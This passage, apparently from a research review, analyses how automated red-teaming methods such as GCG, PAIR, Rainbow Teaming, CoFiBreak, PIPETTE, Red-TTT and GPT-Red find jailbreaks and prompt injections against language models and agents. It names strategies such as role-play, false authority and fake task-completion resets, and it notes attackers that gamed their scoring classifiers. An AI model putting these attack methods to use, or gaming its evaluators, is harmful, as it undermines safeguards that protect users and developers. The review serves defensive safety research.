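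These attackers chose their own topics, so the 134 clusters could cover many topics but only a few strategies. The researchers also ran a cross-attack test, which doesn't rely on clusters. They trained copies of the target, each to refuse one method's attacks, then tested every copy against the other methods. Stable-GFlowNet's attacks still succeeded 22.5% of the time against the copy trained to refuse the plain GFlowNet's attacks. In the reverse test, the plain GFlowNet's attacks succeeded 0.03% of the time. Stable-GFlowNet therefore found failures that the plain GFlowNet's data didn't cover, although the test doesn't show whether they involved new strategies or new topics.

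### Retraining the target

An attacker may also find new kinds of attacks if its usual ones stop working. Yun and colleagues' method, Active Attacks, trains a GFlowNet attacker against the target for a while and adds the successful attacks to a collection. It then trains the target to refuse everything in the collection. Next, it resets the attacker to its starting weights, clears the attacker's store of recent attacks, and trains it again against the updated target. After several rounds, the method trains a final attacker to imitate the attacks collected across all rounds.

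In the six-strategy example, the first attacker might settle on E. Once the target refuses E, a fresh attacker could settle on D, and the next one on C. Each attacker would be narrow, but together they would cover several strategies. Starting fresh helps because an attacker that had almost stopped writing D might take a very long time to try it again. F would still appear only once in 10,000 attempts at the start of each round, but fewer of the other strategies would still succeed.

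This helps explain an apparent conflict with Tava's experiments, where training the target delayed the attacker's narrowing but didn't prevent it. Tava kept training the same attacker and measured its current attacks. Active Attacks gets much of its variety by pooling the work of several attackers. (Wallace and colleagues also changed what the attacker faces, training GPT-Red against a population of defenders.)

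Active Attacks outperformed an ordinary GFlowNet when each attacked a target trained to resist the other. Active Attacks succeeded in 31.28% of its attacks, compared with 0.07% for the GFlowNet. Retraining the target added only about 6% to the training time. Diversity leveled off after about five rounds. Adding the Active Attacks procedure to two other reinforcement-learning methods also made their attacks stronger.

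However, the evidence for diversity is mostly about harms. The researchers noticed that embedding distance could be high while the attacks stayed in a few harm categories, so they introduced a "categorical distance". A classifier assigns each attack one harm category, and the distance between two attacks is 0 if their categories match and 1 if they don't. The average distance is therefore the chance that two randomly chosen attacks fall into different categories. Strategy doesn't affect this distance, so two attacks that use the same strategy count as completely different if their harm categories differ.

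The ordinary GFlowNet's three example attacks all ask how to find out where someone lives. The examples from Active Attacks cover privacy, violence and hate, but they are all plain questions with no obvious attempt to disguise the request. Two are moral questions that the target could answer harmlessly, so the judge's standard for failure may also have been low.

The attacker can succeed again by rephrasing if the target learns to refuse only particular phrasings, but it needs a new strategy if the target learns to recognize the old one. The target could also start refusing harmless requests, which would make the attacks used to train it look more comprehensive than they are. Yun and colleagues found that the retrained target kept its scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, but those tests don't measure unnecessary refusals.

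To estimate coverage, a tester would also need to run the collected attacks on the original target. The later attacks worked on a retrained model, and retraining could have introduced failures the original doesn't have.

### Rewarding rare strategies from a list

CoFiBreak, which Song and colleagues published in October 2026, directly rewards an attacker for varying its strategies. The attacker writes jailbreaks that span several messages. A judge labels the strategies in each message from a fixed list, and the attacker earns a bonus for using strategies that are rare among its other successful attempts at the same goal.

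Write p_{i,k} for the share of strategy k among the labels of attack i, and p̄_k for the average share among the successful attacks in the group. The strategy reward is

R_i = −Σ_k p_{i,k} ln p̄_k − α · (−Σ_k p_{i,k} ln p_{i,k}).

The first term is large when an attack uses strategies that are rare in the rest of the group. The second term, with α = 0.3, slightly favors attacks that concentrate on a few strategies.

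Suppose ten attacks succeed, nine with role-play alone and one with a false claim of authority. Each role-play attack gets −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, and the false-authority attack gets −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. If the tenth attack had also used role-play alone, all ten would have received zero, however original their wording.

A second reward discourages the attacker from reusing the same persona, framing or format within a strategy. It increases with an attack's distance from earlier attacks and from others in its group, measured between embeddings after information about the goal is removed. Changing only the wording can earn this reward, but not the strategy reward, as long as the judge labels the strategy correctly. Only attacks that pass a threshold for effectiveness can earn either reward.

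To test the result, the researchers counted strategies using a different list, which had 397 entries. They compared CoFiBreak with SEMA, an attacker trained only for success, after the same number of successful attacks. CoFiBreak used 1.9 times as many strategies against GPT-5-mini, 1.6 times as many against Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 times as many against Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is more direct evidence of strategic diversity than the cluster counts and harm categories above.

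CoFiBreak was also effective, though not always the best. With ten attempts per goal on AdvBench, it succeeded on 71.0% of goals against Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 24.4% for SEMA. SEMA did better against GPT-5-mini, succeeding on 26.9% of goals compared with 20.0% for CoFiBreak. Neither target was part of CoFiBreak's training, which used only a small Llama model.

The researchers also removed parts of the method and tested each version on 30 goals, with five attempts per goal:

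| Version | Attack success rate (first attempt) | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 66.7% | 0.259 |
| No strategy reward | 57.3% | 0.235 |
| No wording reward | 60.0% | 0.177 |
| No threshold for effectiveness | 41.3% | 0.321 |

The threshold clearly matters, since without it the attacker became more diverse but much less successful. The effect of the strategy reward is harder to judge from the table. Removing it barely changed embedding diversity, but that measure is only weakly sensitive to strategy. Counting the distinct strategies each version used would have been a better test of whether this reward produced the additional strategies.

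The main limitation is the fixed list, because an attack whose strategy isn't on it earns no strategy reward. The judge failed to find a listed strategy in at most 1.17% of attacks in the main run, either because the attacker rarely went beyond the list or because the judge fitted unlisted strategies into listed categories. CoFiBreak encourages an attacker to use more of the strategies people have already named, but it does little to reward discovering others.

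### Learning the list during training

PIPETTE, published in November 2026, tries to remove that limitation for prompt injections. It builds on He and colleagues' comparison of RL-Hammer and PISmith. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the 560 training tasks at least once and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282.

Despite this, training a copy of Qwen3-4B on PISmith's attacks by reinforcement learning gave it weaker protection. The researchers also tried fine-tuning on examples of correct behavior, and a second target. They tested each copy on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three kinds of attack it hadn't seen. The table shows the attack success rate, as a share of tasks, for the most successful of the three. The last column gives the results for PIPETTE's own attacks.

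| Target and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer | Trained on PISmith | Trained on PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's data gave worse protection than RL-Hammer's in three of the four cases. With 40 tasks, each task accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The two collections differ by eight tasks in the first row, two in the last and one in each of the others. PISmith's higher success rate brought no clear benefit, but only the first row suggests that its data was much worse.

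He and colleagues suspected that PISmith had applied the same few strategies to more tasks. To check, they built a strategy dictionary from the successful attacks:

1. A language model reads each attack and writes one or more records, each with a name for the strategy, the passage that carries it out and an explanation of how it redirects the agent. The explanation leaves out details of the task.
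2. An encoder turns each explanation into an embedding.
3. An algorithm looks for 32 basic components, called strategy primitives, that can be combined to approximate all the explanations.
4. A language model names each primitive, based on the explanations that best match it, and the system merges near-duplicates.

The third step solves

min over D and Γ of ½ ‖X − DΓ‖² + α ‖Γ‖₁.

The columns of X are the embedded explanations, the columns of D are the primitives, and Γ contains the weights that combine them. The first term measures how badly the combinations reproduce the explanations. The second adds up the sizes of the weights, which favors using only a few primitives for each explanation. One of the resulting primitives is a false claim that the agent has finished its task, combined with a reset of its instructions. Another is presenting the attacker's request as workflow data, such as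 an item on a to-do list.

The explainability score measures how well a dictionary accounts for a new attack. The system finds the combination of primitives closest to the attack's explanation and shows the five most important primitives to a grader model. The grader rates from 1 to 5 how completely they explain the attack, and the system converts the rating to a scale from 0 to 1. A reworded version of a known attack should score near 1, and an attack with an entirely new strategy should score near 0.

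The researchers tested the dictionaries on ChatInject, a set of unseen attacks that imitate the formatting of a conversation. If an attacker keeps finding relevant strategies, its dictionary should explain these attacks increasingly well. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score leveled off at about 0.20, while PISmith's stagnated or fell after the first two measurements. PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. On Llama-3.1-8B, RL-Hammer's score leveled off at about 0.35 and PIPETTE's reached 0.77.

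The grader gives a 2, which becomes 0.25, when the primitives account for anything from 30% to 75% of an attack's weighted components, so these scores aren't percentages of strategies covered. The researchers haven't compared the grader's ratings with human judgments. ChatInject is only one family of attacks, so a high score on it doesn't show that the attacker has found most of the other ways to redirect an agent.

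PIPETTE also uses the score during training. Besides the usual reward for success, its attacker earns

R_cov(x) = success(x) · [1 − ES(D, x)],

where success(x) is 1 or 0 and ES is the explainability score under the current dictionary D. A successful attack with a new strategy earns almost the full bonus, and a paraphrase of a known strategy earns almost none. Failed attacks earn nothing, so the attacker can't collect the bonus by writing nonsense that no primitive explains.

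The system rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps, so a newly discovered strategy stops earning the bonus after the next rebuild. With a fixed reference set, the attacker could keep earning the bonus by repeating that strategy. The system also keeps the older records, so the attacker can't earn the bonus again by returning to an abandoned strategy. It adds a new attack only if the attack's score is below 0.5, because thousands of near-copies would otherwise dominate the dictionary.

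Of the remedies described here, this one comes closest to rewarding new strategies themselves. New wording alone shouldn't earn the reward, and a strategy doesn't need to be on an existing list to count. The method depends on two language models, one to describe strategies and one to grade them. An attacker might learn to write familiar attacks so that these models wrongly label them as new, and having people read the attacks would help rule that out.

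PIPETTE's attacks were the best training data in all four rows of the table, but the strategy reward may not be the only reason. Its attacker worked on 12 tasks per training step, compared with four for the other two, and produced the largest collections of successful attacks. It was also first fine-tuned on some simple attacks from AgentDojo, the benchmark that supplied the test tasks, although the researchers excluded those attacks from the tests. Training the same attacker without the strategy reward would show how much the reward contributed.

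The second half of PIPETTE trains the target to look for instructions in the data it reads and to check that each planned action serves the user's request. The target also gets feedback on individual words, based on whether each word would be more likely if someone had told the target to ignore the injection or to obey it. With both halves, the strongest adaptive attack tested on GPT-OSS-20B succeeded on 10% of tasks, down from 92.5%, and the model remained about as good at its ordinary work. Those attacks came from a small, 4-billion-parameter model with about 250 attempts per task, so a stronger attacker might do better.

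Even an ideal strategy reward can make a strategy more common only after the attacker has succeeded with it. PIPETTE's attacker writes 72 attacks in each of 250 steps, or 18,000 in total. If it used strategy F as often as people do in the six-strategy example, it would have about an 80% chance of succeeding with F at least once. If early training had made F ten times rarer, the chance would be only about 15%.

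## What do search-based attack generators reach?

A search-based attacker can save a single success with strategy F and build on it without waiting for training to reinforce it. It still has to find F first, and its chances of doing so depend on how it writes new attempts and which ones it keeps.

*Learning to Coordinate* (2026) lists five kinds of search, which fall into three families. The first is gradient optimization. The second, genetic search and template mutation, varies a stock of existing attacks. In the third, iterative refinement and branching search, a language model rewrites its earlier attempts.

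### Gradient search over tokens

The best-known gradient method, GCG, attaches a string of tokens to a harmful request and changes the string until the target is likely to comply. Write x for the request, s for the string and y* for the opening of a compliant answer. The search minimizes

L(s) = −ln p_M(y* | x, s),

where p_M is the probability that the target M assigns to that opening. With 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about two million ways to change a single token, far too many to test at every step. The gradient of L gives a cheap estimate of which changes would help most. The search tests a sample of those, keeps the best one and repeats.

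Computing the gradient requires the target's weights. Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, ran GCG on two open models but not on GPT-5-Mini, whose weights aren't public. A tester can look for strings on an open model and try them on a closed one, but the search can't adjust the strings if they fail there.

GCG can produce strings that no person or language model would be likely to write. (Whether these strings show a limit of human attackers is a separate question.) GCG is much worse at producing a coherent story or a false claim of authority. Turning a random string into either one would take many changes at once, and most of the partial versions would score worse than the string they replaced, so the search stays at a local optimum. GCG also optimizes only the opening of the answer, which can agree to the request even when the rest is useless.

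### Tree search with a rewriting model

PAIR, the method WildTeaming was compared with, needs only the target's replies. An attacker model writes an attempt, a judge rates the target's reply from 1 to 10, and the attacker model uses the reply and rating to revise the attempt. TAP, its successor, writes several revisions of each attempt, drops the weak or off-topic ones, and continues from the rest. Both methods try to raise the judge's rating for one goal at a time.

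These methods can produce any fluent attack that the rewriting model might write, but almost never a GCG-style string. What the model writes also depends on its instructions. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li et al., 2026) reproduces the instructions that PAIR and TAP share in its experiments. These recommend disguising sensitive words, then role-play, then something more creative, and their two worked examples are a fictional framing and a word game. The search therefore starts near strategies that people already knew.

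A search may also stay close to its starting point. Hu and colleagues gave each method 120 attempts per goal, using attackers built on a 7-billion-parameter model. Averaged over three attackers and four targets, PAIR succeeded on 14% of goals and TAP on 15%. The same attackers succeeded on 56% when they wrote 120 independent attempts without using feedback. Revising seems to have kept PAIR and TAP close to poor first ideas, though a stronger rewriting model might make better use of the targets' replies.

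### Evolutionary search and MAP-Elites

Evolutionary search keeps a population of attacks, alters or combines them, and retains the ones that score best. It also needs only the target model's replies and a score. If attacks are selected on score alone, the descendants of one strong attack can take over the population, much as an RL-trained attacker converges on one strategy.

MAP-Elites, a method from 2015, prevents this by making attacks compete only with others of the same kind. It belongs to a family called quality-diversity search, which looks for a set of solutions that are each good and differ from one another. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, applied it to attacks on language models:

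1. The researchers choose descriptors, the features by which attacks should differ. They used ten risk categories, such as self-harm, and ten attack styles, such as role-play. This gives a grid of 100 cells, called the archive.
2. A language model writes initial attacks to put in the cells.
3. In each iteration, the search picks a stored attack at random, along with a different cell to aim for. It favors cells whose current attacks are weak.
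4. A second prompt-driven step, the mutation, rewrites the attack to fit the new cell's risk category and then its style. If the result is too similar to its parent, the search discards it.
5. The target answers the new attack. A judge compares this answer with the answer to the attack already in the cell.
6. The attack that drew the more harmful answer keeps the cell, and the cycle repeats.

After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the 100 stored attacks worked on Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B. In a search for trivia questions that a model would get wrong, the method filled 97% of the grid when it started from stored questions, compared with 90% when it wrote every question from scratch. A framing that works for one risk category often needs only small changes to work for another.

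This ease of transfer can make a full grid misleading, since a hundred filled cells could represent only a handful of failure modes. Without the similarity check in step 4, success rose to 99%, but self-BLEU also rose, from 0.42 to 0.79, because the search reused effective prompts across many cells.

Measured success also depends on the scorer. Samvelyan and colleagues compared their method, Rainbow Teaming, with PAIR on 100 harmful goals, using the same rewriting model for both. Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 41 goals and PAIR on 11 according to one classifier, but on 7 and 1 according to another. The choice of classifier changed the result about as much as the choice of method. In a separate test on cyberattacks, the automatic scorer marked every stored attack as successful, but human experts agreed on only 80–94% of them, depending on the target.

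### What 80 filled cells mean

Suppose a search ends with a working attack in 80 of the 100 cells. It has covered 80% of the grid, but its coverage of the failure surface depends on what the grid leaves out. To keep the arithmetic simple, count each pair of risk category and style as one failure mode, and suppose the target is vulnerable to every pair:

| Styles that work on the target | Failure modes (with ten risk categories) | Share found |
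|---|---|---|
| 10, all of them listed | 100 | 80% |
| 15, of which 5 are unlisted | 150 | 53% |
| 40, of which 30 are unlisted | 400 | 20% |

The tester sees the same 80 filled cells in all three cases.

In Rainbow Teaming, an attack style that isn't on the list has no cell in the archive. An attack in that style can enter only under another label, because the search files each attack under the style the rewriting model was asked to use, without checking what the model wrote. The attack would also have to beat the one already in that cell, and the tester would see only a filled cell for slang or role-play. In the six-strategy example, a list of styles compiled from 1,000 human attempts would probably omit F, so a search could fill every cell without anyone learning that F exists.

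Even a filled cell may contain many failures that the search hasn't found. Samvelyan and colleagues built 15 archives of attacks for Llama 2-chat 7B, trained the model to refuse the attacks in 12 of them, and tested it on the other three. The success rate of those held-out attacks fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the search again on the retrained model, 39% of the attacks in the new archive worked. The new search used the same grid, so these were further failures in cells that the earlier archives had already filled, although retraining may have created some of them.

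A filled cell doesn't always contain a failure, either. Munshi and colleagues laid out a 25 × 25 grid, with one axis for how indirect a request is and one for how much authority it claims. A cell counts as filled once any prompt lands in it, and as a failure if the judges' harm score exceeds 0.5. Each method had 15,000 queries:

| Method | Llama-3-8B: filled / failures | GPT-OSS-20B: filled / failures | GPT-5-Mini: filled / failures |
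|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 33 / 30 | 5 / 3 | 56 / 0 |
| TAP | 261 / 255 | 160 / 68 | 188 / 0 |
| PAIR | 384 / 291 | 395 / 73 | 366 / 0 |
| MAP-Elites | 394 / 370 | 227 / 146 | 452 / 0 |

(The table omits GCG because its published figures for Llama-3-8B contradict each other: 45 filled cells, but 173 with failures.)

MAP-Elites filled the most cells on GPT-5-Mini, where it found no failures. On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled far more cells than MAP-Elites but found half as many failures. MAP-Elites had an advantage in filling cells, since half of its mutations moved a prompt along the two axes that defined the grid.

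The zeros for GPT-5-Mini depend on the scorer. The highest score for every method was exactly 0.50, the threshold, and the average in the MAP-Elites archive was 0.47. That average is strangely high for a model that kept refusing, so the judges may have given refusals middling scores. With a slightly lower threshold, much of the archive would count as failures.

In this grid, descriptors can be too fine as well as too coarse. A slightly more forceful version of the same false claim of authority can land in a new cell, while two unrelated strategies share a cell if they are equally indirect and claim equal authority. The 370 failures on Llama-3-8B are therefore not a count of distinct strategies.

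### Can a full grid rule out a severe failure?

In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) studied what a developer can conclude after repairing the failures in part of a grid. Their targets are models that grade the steps of a mathematical solution, but the argument applies to any grid. They prove that the share of repaired cells alone doesn't limit how severe the worst remaining cell can be, because even if the search missed only one cell, that cell may be the worst.

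They illustrated this with a simulated grid of 576 cells whose severities they knew in advance. Repairing 82% of the cells left a failure 95% as severe as the original worst one, and repairing 96% still left one 62% as severe. The share of cells repaired does limit the average severity. If severity runs from 0 to 1 and the developer has fully repaired 80% of the cells, the average over the grid is at most 0.2.

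A limit on the worst case needs a measure of distance between attacks. Suppose that every possible attack lies within a distance r of one that the developer has tested, that no tested attack still causes a failure worse than ε, and that severity changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then no remaining failure is worse than

ε + L · r.

For attacks written in ordinary language, r and L are the hard part. Changing a single word can turn a refusal into compliance, which makes L very large under most distances, and nobody can list every possible attack to check r. Shihab and Afrin also note that new kinds of attack may lie outside their 5 × 5 grid.

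### More attacks in the same grid

Several successors to Rainbow Teaming improve the search but keep a fixed list of attack styles. *T-MAP* (2026) adapts the method to agents that use tools and stores the agent's actions along with each attack. It takes its risk categories and styles from earlier work.

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) keeps every sufficiently strong attack in each cell of its archive instead of only one. Against Ministral-8B, this produced an average of 10,418 distinct prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. Word diversity was about the same for both, but the RainbowPlus score was computed on a version of the archive with only one attack per cell, so it can't show whether the thousands of additional prompts differ from others in the same cell.

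Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, combine a grid with reinforcement learning. They train four attackers and assign each a few styles. An attacker earns its reward only if the attack works and the judges recognize the requested risk category and style, so it can't collect the full reward by repeating one framing everywhere. The researchers report 27.63% more coverage (the share of cells filled) than earlier training methods.

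Their grid has 14 risk categories and 11 styles. Ten of the styles resemble Rainbow Teaming's. The eleventh, which the researchers added by hand, is a plain request with no disguise. This is the simplest attack, and the grid had no cell for it before then. The list still has no entry for faking the target's own reasoning or for escalating gradually over several messages.

### Searches that extend their own list

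*EvoFlint* (Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) keeps the risk categories but drops the list of styles. Its search evolves plans for whole conversations. Each plan is a sequence of phases, each with an aim and a maximum number of messages, and an attacker model improvises the wording. A language model edits and combines plans, and writes about one in ten from scratch.

Within each risk category, the search compares embeddings of the plans' descriptions. It measures a plan's novelty as the average distance to its nearest neighbors, and compares the plan's strength only with theirs. It can therefore keep a moderately strong plan that is unlike the others, while dropping yet another near-copy of the best plan. Strength includes both a plan's success rate and the most harmful reply it has drawn, so the search can build on a plan that almost worked.

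EvoFlint succeeded on 35.8% of 159 harmful goals against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 59.7% against GPT-5.4. It averaged 72.1% across four targets, compared with 44.0% for X-Teaming, the best earlier method in the test. These are percentages of goals, so they don't show how many strategies the search found. Without the style list, EvoFlint also relies on the encoder to distinguish strategies, and the encoder may treat two descriptions of the same strategy as far apart. The search's first plans came from a language model that wrote variations on published attacks.

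*TreeTeaming* (Li, Li and Shao, 2026) attacks models that read images as well as text. A language model starts from a single example and grows a tree of attack strategies, with each branch a category of strategies. If a strategy's success rate is above a threshold, the language model refines it, up to twice. Otherwise, the language model adds a new strategy, under an existing category or a new one. The threshold falls from 40% toward 10% as the tree grows, which shifts effort from inventing strategies to improving them.

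TreeTeaming had the highest attack success rate, as a share of test questions, on 11 of 12 targets. On GPT-4o it reached 87.6%, while an earlier method with one fixed strategy reached 97.8%. But that method failed completely on two weaker models, so TreeTeaming worked on a much wider range of targets. Its strategies were also more diverse than all the public ones combined, judging by the embeddings of their names and prompts. However, its tree can hold only 15 strategies, and the attacker has to carry them out with 11 image tools that people chose.

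Other projects evolve the attack procedure itself. *RedDarwin* (2026) starts from known jailbreak methods written as programs and lets a language model change how they build prompts, search, and respond to the target. This can reach attacks that rewriting a single prompt can't, such as ones that use intermediate results in a new way.

*AgenticRed* (2026) evolves whole red-teaming systems. It describes the strategies in its most successful system as emergent because they weren't in the archive the search started from. But they weren't new to the field, since the system drew on published jailbreak techniques that the language model had learned in training. So even without a fixed list, the search depends on what the model proposing additions tends to suggest. If a technique like F was very rare in that model's training data, leaving room for it in the archive won't help much.

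### Updating the attacker during the search

The attacker's weights stay fixed in all the prompt-rewriting searches above except the grid-trained one. If such an attacker rarely writes the kind of prompt that would work, further attempts bring diminishing returns. Hu and colleagues saw this when they drew 2,048 independent attempts per goal against Llama-3-8B.

Red-TTT is a hybrid of search and reinforcement learning. For each goal, the attacker writes eight attempts, scores the target's replies, updates a small set of added weights, and writes eight more. After 15 rounds, or 120 attempts, Red-TTT discards the added weights and starts the next goal with the original attacker, so what it converged on for one goal doesn't carry over to the next.

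The update differs from GRPO, which reinforces every attempt with an above-average reward. A search needs only one attack that works, so Red-TTT uses

A_i = exp(β · r_i) / Σ_j exp(β · r_j) − 1/n,

where r_i is the reward of attempt i, n is the number of attempts, and β rises to 5 by the last round. Suppose one attempt earns 1, three earn 0.5 and four earn nothing. The average is 0.31, so GRPO would reinforce four of them. With β = 5, Red-TTT gives the best attempt an advantage of 0.66 and the three middling ones −0.06, so only the best becomes more likely. The method also keeps the best attempts from earlier rounds and trains on them again.

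The researchers compared this with 120 independent attempts by the same attackers with frozen weights. The figures are shares of goals, averaged over four targets:

| Starting attacker | Frozen weights | Red-TTT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B with a plain instruction | 38% | 57% |
| The same model with fixed rewriting rules | 68% | 81% |
| Jailbreak-R1, already trained by reinforcement learning | 61% | 79% |

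Red-TTT was better in all 12 combinations of attacker and target, and raised the average from 55.9% to 72.4%. Against Llama-3-8B, the plainly instructed attacker with frozen weights would have needed about 17 times as many attempts to match Red-TTT. The gain depends on the set-up, though. In the same test, Red-TTT reached 66% with 15 rounds of eight attempts but only 46% with three rounds of 40, slightly below the frozen attacker's 49%. A GRPO-style update reached 50%.

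The reward and the final score both relied on the same classifier, so the attacker could have learned to exploit its errors. To check, Hu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash re-score the plainly instructed attacker's results with the same grading instructions:

| Target | Frozen → Red-TTT, original classifier | Frozen → Red-TTT, Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 49.0% → 66.0% | 37.5% → 45.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27.5% → 47.5% | 3.5% → 7.5% |
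| gpt-4.1-mini | 49.0% → 71.5% | 36.5% → 49.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.0% → 44.0% | 23.5% → 35.5% |

Red-TTT stayed ahead on every target, but by a smaller margin. On gpt-oss-20b, Gemini rejected most of both attackers' successes, so the search there had mainly found inputs that the classifier misclassified.

Hu and colleagues didn't count strategies, so new strategies or better-worded versions of old ones may have achieved the additional goals. Red-TTT's update concentrates on the best attempt so far, which favors depth. It could make F common within a few rounds of a single success.

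## Which kind of attacker finds more in direct comparisons?

Most results so far compare automated attackers with each other. Only a few studies include people, and they seem to disagree. People did far better than machines in 2024, while a machine did far better than people in 2026. But the studies counted successes in different ways and gave people and machines different numbers of attempts.

### Conversations against single messages (2024)

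Li and colleagues collected their human jailbreaks to compare people with six automated methods, including GCG and PAIR. The attacks used 240 harmful requests from the public benchmark HarmBench and targeted four versions of the open model Llama 3 8B, each with a different defense against jailbreaks.

For each goal, one red teamer had up to 30 minutes. If the attempt only partly worked, a second red teamer started from scratch, and if a reviewer rejected a claimed success, a third could try. The automated methods ran at the benchmark's default settings. The researchers also gave these methods a combined score, which counted a goal as met if any of the six succeeded.

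Human attackers beat that combined score by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points on the three defenses that the researchers could test directly. On the fourth defense, CYGNET, they succeeded on 70.4% of goals. CYGNET's developers had reported 0% for automated attacks, although in a different set-up.

The format probably explains much of the gap. People could hold a conversation, and about 92% of their successful jailbreaks took more than one message. The automated methods had to fit each attack into a single message. The researchers left out Crescendo, an automated attack that holds conversations, because its code wasn't available yet. Later attackers such as CoFiBreak and EvoFlint aren't limited to a single message, so the result is a poor guide to how people compare with current automated attackers.

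Another finding may have held up better. People had more success against CYGNET than against a defense called RR, while the automated attacks had less. A low success rate for automated attacks therefore didn't mean that a target was safe from people.

### People with and without scripts (2024–25)

Crucible is a free online platform where users try to make language models reveal secrets or misuse connected tools. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 Crucible challenges. Automated approaches succeeded in 69.5% of cases and manual ones in 47.6%, counting each user's work on one challenge as one case.

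"Automated" here means a person used a script to send attempts. In 187 of the 347 automated cases, the user had also worked on the same challenge by hand. These mixed approaches succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for purely automated ones. The study therefore compares people who had scripts with people who didn't, and provides little evidence about attacker models.

Automated sessions also averaged far more attempts than manual ones, 472.5 compared with 8.0. The gap is partly a result of the labeling, because the researchers' first rules marked any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual. Still, volume clearly helped in some cases. One automated session failed 613 times before it succeeded, and few people would have kept going that long by hand.

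Users chose whether to automate, which could bias the result in either direction. Those who wrote scripts may have been more skilled or determined, which would exaggerate the benefit of automation. But people also have more reason to write a script when a challenge is hard, and that would hide some of the benefit.

### *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025)

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defense and raised the rate above 90% for most of them.

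They used reinforcement learning on four of the defenses, and also tried gradient search on one of those. For reinforcement learning, a model without safety training wrote an attack, saw the target's response and a score, and revised the attack over five rounds. They ran 32 such sessions for each test case, then used GRPO to update the model's weights. This attack reached a 100% success rate against a jailbreak defense called Circuit Breakers. On the defense where they tried both methods, reinforcement learning reached 98% and gradient search reached 96%.

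This attacker also learned to exploit the scoring. In one set-up, it raised its score by repeating a string so often that the target was likely to echo it. The researchers checked all the attacks by hand to keep such cases out of the results.

The other eight defenses faced both a search-based attacker and human attackers. The search used a form of MAP-Elites in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts and a critic model rated the results from 1 to 10. Its grid sorted attacks by length and diversity, so it didn't reserve cells for particular strategies. Each search could query the target up to 800 times.

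The human attackers took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They attacked agents in AgentDojo scenarios and could watch each agent's reasoning and tool calls. Shorter successful attacks earned more points, so participants had a reason to keep revising attacks that already worked.

The search and the competition had 29 scenarios in common, where a scenario includes a particular model and defense:

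| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best individual who tried every scenario | 75% |
| Search, with up to 800 queries | 69% |
| Two other individuals who tried every scenario | Below 69% |

In the first row, a scenario counts as broken if anyone broke it, which gives people a large advantage. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. The search had only one run per scenario. Nasr and colleagues saw large differences between runs and expect that several independent runs would have done much better. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so four runs of 200 queries might have beaten one run of 800.

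Comparing the search with individuals is fairer, though only three people tried every scenario, and they didn't put the same effort into each. The best of them beat the search by about two scenarios, which suggests the search was roughly as good as a strong individual and worse than a crowd.

The search tried encodings, different languages, unusual formats, and disguises such as fake system logs. The researchers noticed no completely new strategy among its attacks, but they describe this as an impression "at a glance". They didn't count the strategies either side used, so they could have missed a rare new one.

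The study covers reinforcement learning, search and people, but its results can't be used to rank all three, because no defense that faced the reinforcement-learning attack also faced the search or people. The 100% for reinforcement learning against Circuit Breakers can't be compared directly with the 69% for the search, because the targets, goals and judges differed.

### How GPT-Red trains

GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, combines reinforcement learning with search. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5 and trained it for about as much computing time as the reinforcement learning behind a recent production model. One round of training works like this:

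1. The training system picks a task, a defender to carry it out, and a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as a web page or an email.
2. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as leaking private data, and usually the user's latest message.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack and tests it on the defender through a tool. The tool returns the defender's actions and feedback from judges, often with the probabilities the defender assigned to its words. GPT-Red can then revise the attack and test it again.
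4. GPT-Red submits one final attack. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by ignoring a required format, and these earn no reward.
5. The defender meets the final attack during its task. Reinforcement learning then updates both models, based on how well each did.

Step 3 is a search, and GPT-Red learns from the reward to search well. It can write code that tests many variants of an attack at once. In one example, it worked out a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing the possibilities.

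The defenders include earlier OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5. When the researchers trained only the attacker, it became good at beating the defender it was trained against, but did worse against other defenders and was more likely to repeat itself. One strong attack is less likely to work on every defender when there are many, each robust to different attacks.

### GPT-Red against people and GPT-5.5

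The main test used an internal copy of the second Gray Swan competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red wasn't trained on the test's scenarios or goals. It succeeded on 84% of scenarios, and people succeeded on 13%, according to OpenAI's announcement of the system.

It isn't clear how OpenAI calculated the 13%. Wallace and colleagues say they compared average attack success rates, so it probably isn't the share of scenarios that people collectively broke. Dziemian and colleagues found that this share was at least 35% for every model in the original competition, including GPT-5.1. The 13% is also higher than the success rate per attempt, which was at most 8.5% for any model.

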